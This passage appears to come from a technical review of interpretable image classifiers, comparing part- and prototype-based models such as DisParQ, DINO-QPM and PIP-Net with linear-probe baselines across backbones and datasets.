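The description loses so little accuracy partly because it can hold 5,792 bits, nearly 600 times the 10 bits needed to name one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Listing the 16 parts takes 160 bits, assigning the 1,024 positions takes 4,096, and the appearance codes take 1,536. Without the appearance codes, accuracy on PartImageNet dropped by 12.2 points to about 77%.

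The transformer also makes the model harder to interpret, because nobody can follow its 23 million parameters the way one can follow ProtoPNet's weighted sum. It may not be essential, since replacing it with a plain average lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points in an earlier stage of training, before the appearance codes became discrete.

Pardyl and colleagues explain a prediction by removing one part at a time and measuring how much the class score falls. In their examples, the four most important parts accounted for 56% to 100% of the total fall. They also asked 120 people to find the region of a new image that matched a given part. People chose correctly 69% of the time with DisParQ and 60% with PIP-Net, compared with 25% expected from guessing. DisParQ's parts seem easier to recognise than PIP-Net's, but they have no names, and its appearance codes are harder to interpret than its parts.

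The gap isn't near zero with every backbone. On PartImageNet, DisParQ lost 0.1 points with DINOv2, 0.2 with SigLIP2, 1.4 with CLIP and 1.9 with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Each figure comes from a single run on 1,206 images, so differences of a few tenths aren't meaningful, but DINOv3 clearly offered no advantage here.

### Five features per bird

*DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) presents a sparse-feature model designed to let a person compare two classes at a glance. The model uses neither named concepts nor prototypes. A small network (an MLP) turns the frozen patch features of DINOv2 into 512 new features and averages each over the image. An optimisation step then selects 50 of them and assigns exactly five to each species, all with the same weight. Brewer's blackbird and the rusty blackbird share four of their five features. The fifth feature of Brewer's blackbird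 is active on the beak, which birders also use to tell the two species apart.

DINO-QPM scored 88.3% on uncropped bird photographs and 94.0% on cars, while a linear probe on DINOv2 scored 87.9% and 91.7%. The probe is a weak baseline, partly because it has no MLP, so DINO-QPM can transform the features in ways the probe can't. The probe was also less accurate than it could have been. One that Pardyl and colleagues trained on the same DINOv2 reached 90.4% on birds and 93.2% on cars, which puts DINO-QPM 2.1 points behind on birds and 0.8 points ahead on cars.

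Zimmermann and colleagues trained a version with the MLP and no sparsity, but it reached only 78.1% on birds. Sparsity restricts the model, yet adding it raised accuracy by 10 points, which suggests that the version without it was poorly trained. Part of the difference probably comes from a penalty that discouraged features from being active on the background. Raising that penalty during the final training improved accuracy substantially.

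DINO-QPM's accuracy rose from 83.4% with the small version of DINOv2 to 88.3% with the base version, then fell to 86.5% with the large one (ViT-L). The drop probably happened because ViT-L's patches contain too little information about the whole image, as Zimmermann and colleagues suggest, though they didn't test this directly. DINO-QPM uses only the patches, while linear probes usually use the class token, an extra position in the transformer that collects a summary of the whole image. The cosine similarity between the average patch and the class token, which measures how closely their directions match, was 0.44 in the base model and 0.02 in ViT-L.

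### Do patch features still describe their own patch?

Transformers, like convolutional networks with large receptive fields, can mix distant information into the features of a patch. Some store information about the whole image in patches that show little detail, such as plain sky. Adding a few extra tokens, called registers, to hold this information reduces the problem. DINO-QPM scored 88.3% on a backbone with registers and 83.3% on one without.

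Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested dozens of transformers for a related property, whether the patches covering an object describe that object. They applied the final classifier, which normally takes the class token or a summary of the whole image, to each patch. The patches of an elephant, for example, should score higher for "elephant" than the background does. The table shows how often this was true across a large set of labelled photographs.

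| Backbone | Images in which the object scored higher than the background |
|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | 97.7% |
| DINOv2, base | 97.9% |
| DINOv2, large | 41.1% |
| DINOv2, giant | 96.8% |
| DeiT, small | 1.4% |
| DeiT, base | 92.2% |
| CLIP, base (16-pixel patches) | 2.0% |
| CLIP, large | 4.3% |

All the DINOv2 models have registers. Size doesn't predict the result, since the large DINOv2 fails while the smaller and bigger versions pass. It is also the version on which DINO-QPM did worse than expected. Accuracy doesn't predict the result either, since almost all the classifiers in the study were more than 88% accurate on these photographs, including ones whose background patches scored higher than the object.

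Schaffer and colleagues proved for a toy transformer that such a reversal need not affect accuracy. In effect, the network can store each patch's evidence divided by some number α, as long as a later step multiplies it by α again. The prediction is the same for every α they allow. On average, the object's patch has the higher score when α = 1 and the lower score when α = −1. Training for accuracy alone does not favor either value.

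A reversed patch may still contain local information, because a prototype layer trained on the features can learn to use evidence of either sign. Pardyl and colleagues' results fit this. With CLIP, DisParQ stayed within 1.4 points of the probe. That gap gave little sign that its concepts matched the labelled parts less well than with DINOv2. About 69% of the object's area belonged to a concept that mostly marks the same part, compared with 81.5% with DINOv2.

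Sacha and colleagues' test changes pixels outside a prototype's box. On this test, Janusz and colleagues report that scores fell by an average of 2.9% for ProtoViT and 0.07% for ProtoQuant on DeiT-Small, compared with 23.7% for the original ProtoPNet. By this measure, the newer networks' scores depend much less on pixels outside the box. ProtoQuant's result probably overstates the improvement, because a softmax score close to 1 can stay almost constant when the similarity behind it changes. The location of ProtoQuant's best match moved about as much as ProtoViT's (20.3% compared with 21.7% on the benchmark's scale).

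### Higher accuracy, smaller gaps and harder datasets

Accuracy on bird photographs has risen by 9 points since 2018, while the gap has shrunk by about 1. In 2018 the best single ProtoPNet scored 80.2% on cropped photographs, and the best baseline scored 82.3%. DisParQ scores 89.4% on uncropped photographs, and its baseline scores 90.4%. The ProtoPNet made 12% more errors than its baseline, and DisParQ makes 10% more.

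PIP-Net shows that the two can even move in opposite directions:

| Backbone | Birds: baseline | Birds: PIP-Net | Gap (points) | Cars: baseline | Cars: PIP-Net | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.5% | 82.0% | 2.5 | 89.0% | 86.5% | 2.5 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.4% | 84.3% | 4.1 | 92.4% | 88.2% | 4.2 |
| DINOv2, base | 90.4% | 88.9% | 1.5 | 93.2% | 91.4% | 1.8 |

The first two rows are from Janusz and colleagues, and the last is from Pardyl and colleagues, who kept the backbone frozen. PIP-Net became more accurate with each newer backbone, but its gap grew with ConvNeXt-Tiny because the baseline improved more.

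Pardyl and colleagues compared three methods across datasets on a single backbone, a frozen DINOv2. This shows whether more data or a harder task changes the gap. The last three columns give the gap from a linear probe, in points.

| Dataset | Training images | Linear probe | DisParQ | PIP-Net | ProtoQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 | 1,803,460 | 55.4% | 0.1 | – | – |
| ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 83.4% | 0.2 | – | – |
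| PartImageNet | 20,466 | 89.3% | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Stanford Dogs | 12,000 | 88.6% | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Stanford Cars | 8,144 | 93.2% | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| CUB | 5,994 | 90.4% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Oxford Flowers | 2,040 | 99.7% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

DisParQ's gaps are smallest on the biggest datasets, apart from Flowers, where the probe makes almost no errors. The amount of training data could explain this, since DisParQ learns its parts separately for each dataset and had over 200 times as many images for ImageNet as for birds. But the smaller datasets also require finer distinctions, between similar cars or similar dogs, and PartImageNet has a tiny gap with only 20,466 images. Training on random subsets of ImageNet would separate the two explanations, but the study did not test this. In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) propose learning prototypes from larger unlabelled collections,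 but they tested the idea on heart recordings and sound, not on images.

ProtoQuant's gap of 5.5 points on birds is much larger than the 0 to 2 points reported in the original ProtoQuant paper. The backbones in that paper were fine-tuned on the target dataset before being frozen, while this DINOv2 was not. The label-free CBM also had a larger gap with general-purpose features.

The gap can be small even on a hard dataset. Places365 has by far the lowest baseline in the table, yet DisParQ lost almost nothing there. Two concept models built on CLIP, DN-CBM and CFM, also matched their backbone's 55.1% on Places365, and they lost 0.7 and 1.3 points on ImageNet, respectively. Both take their concepts from a sparse autoencoder, which is trained to reconstruct the backbone's features as a weighted sum of its components. If the reconstruction is good, a linear classifier on the components can nearly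 match a probe on the features, whatever the components are named.

The CBM that lost 12 points on Places365 had to follow a list of words, but it also had an older backbone, SAIL's scores and a penalty on its final weights. With Perception Encoder and CLIP, Tapli and colleagues raised its accuracy from 35.4% to 54.6%, close to what probes on CLIP and DINOv2 achieve. They also report 86.7% on birds, but name ResNet-18 as the backbone in the main text and Perception Encoder in the appendix. Perception Encoder is more plausible, because the ResNet-18 baseline of Oikarinen and colleagues reached only 76.7%. Tapli and colleagues give no linear probe for Perception Encoder on birds, Places365 or the full ImageNet, where their CBM scored 81.6%. The gap of 0.4 points on 100 classes is therefore the only one they measured for named concepts on their strongest backbone.
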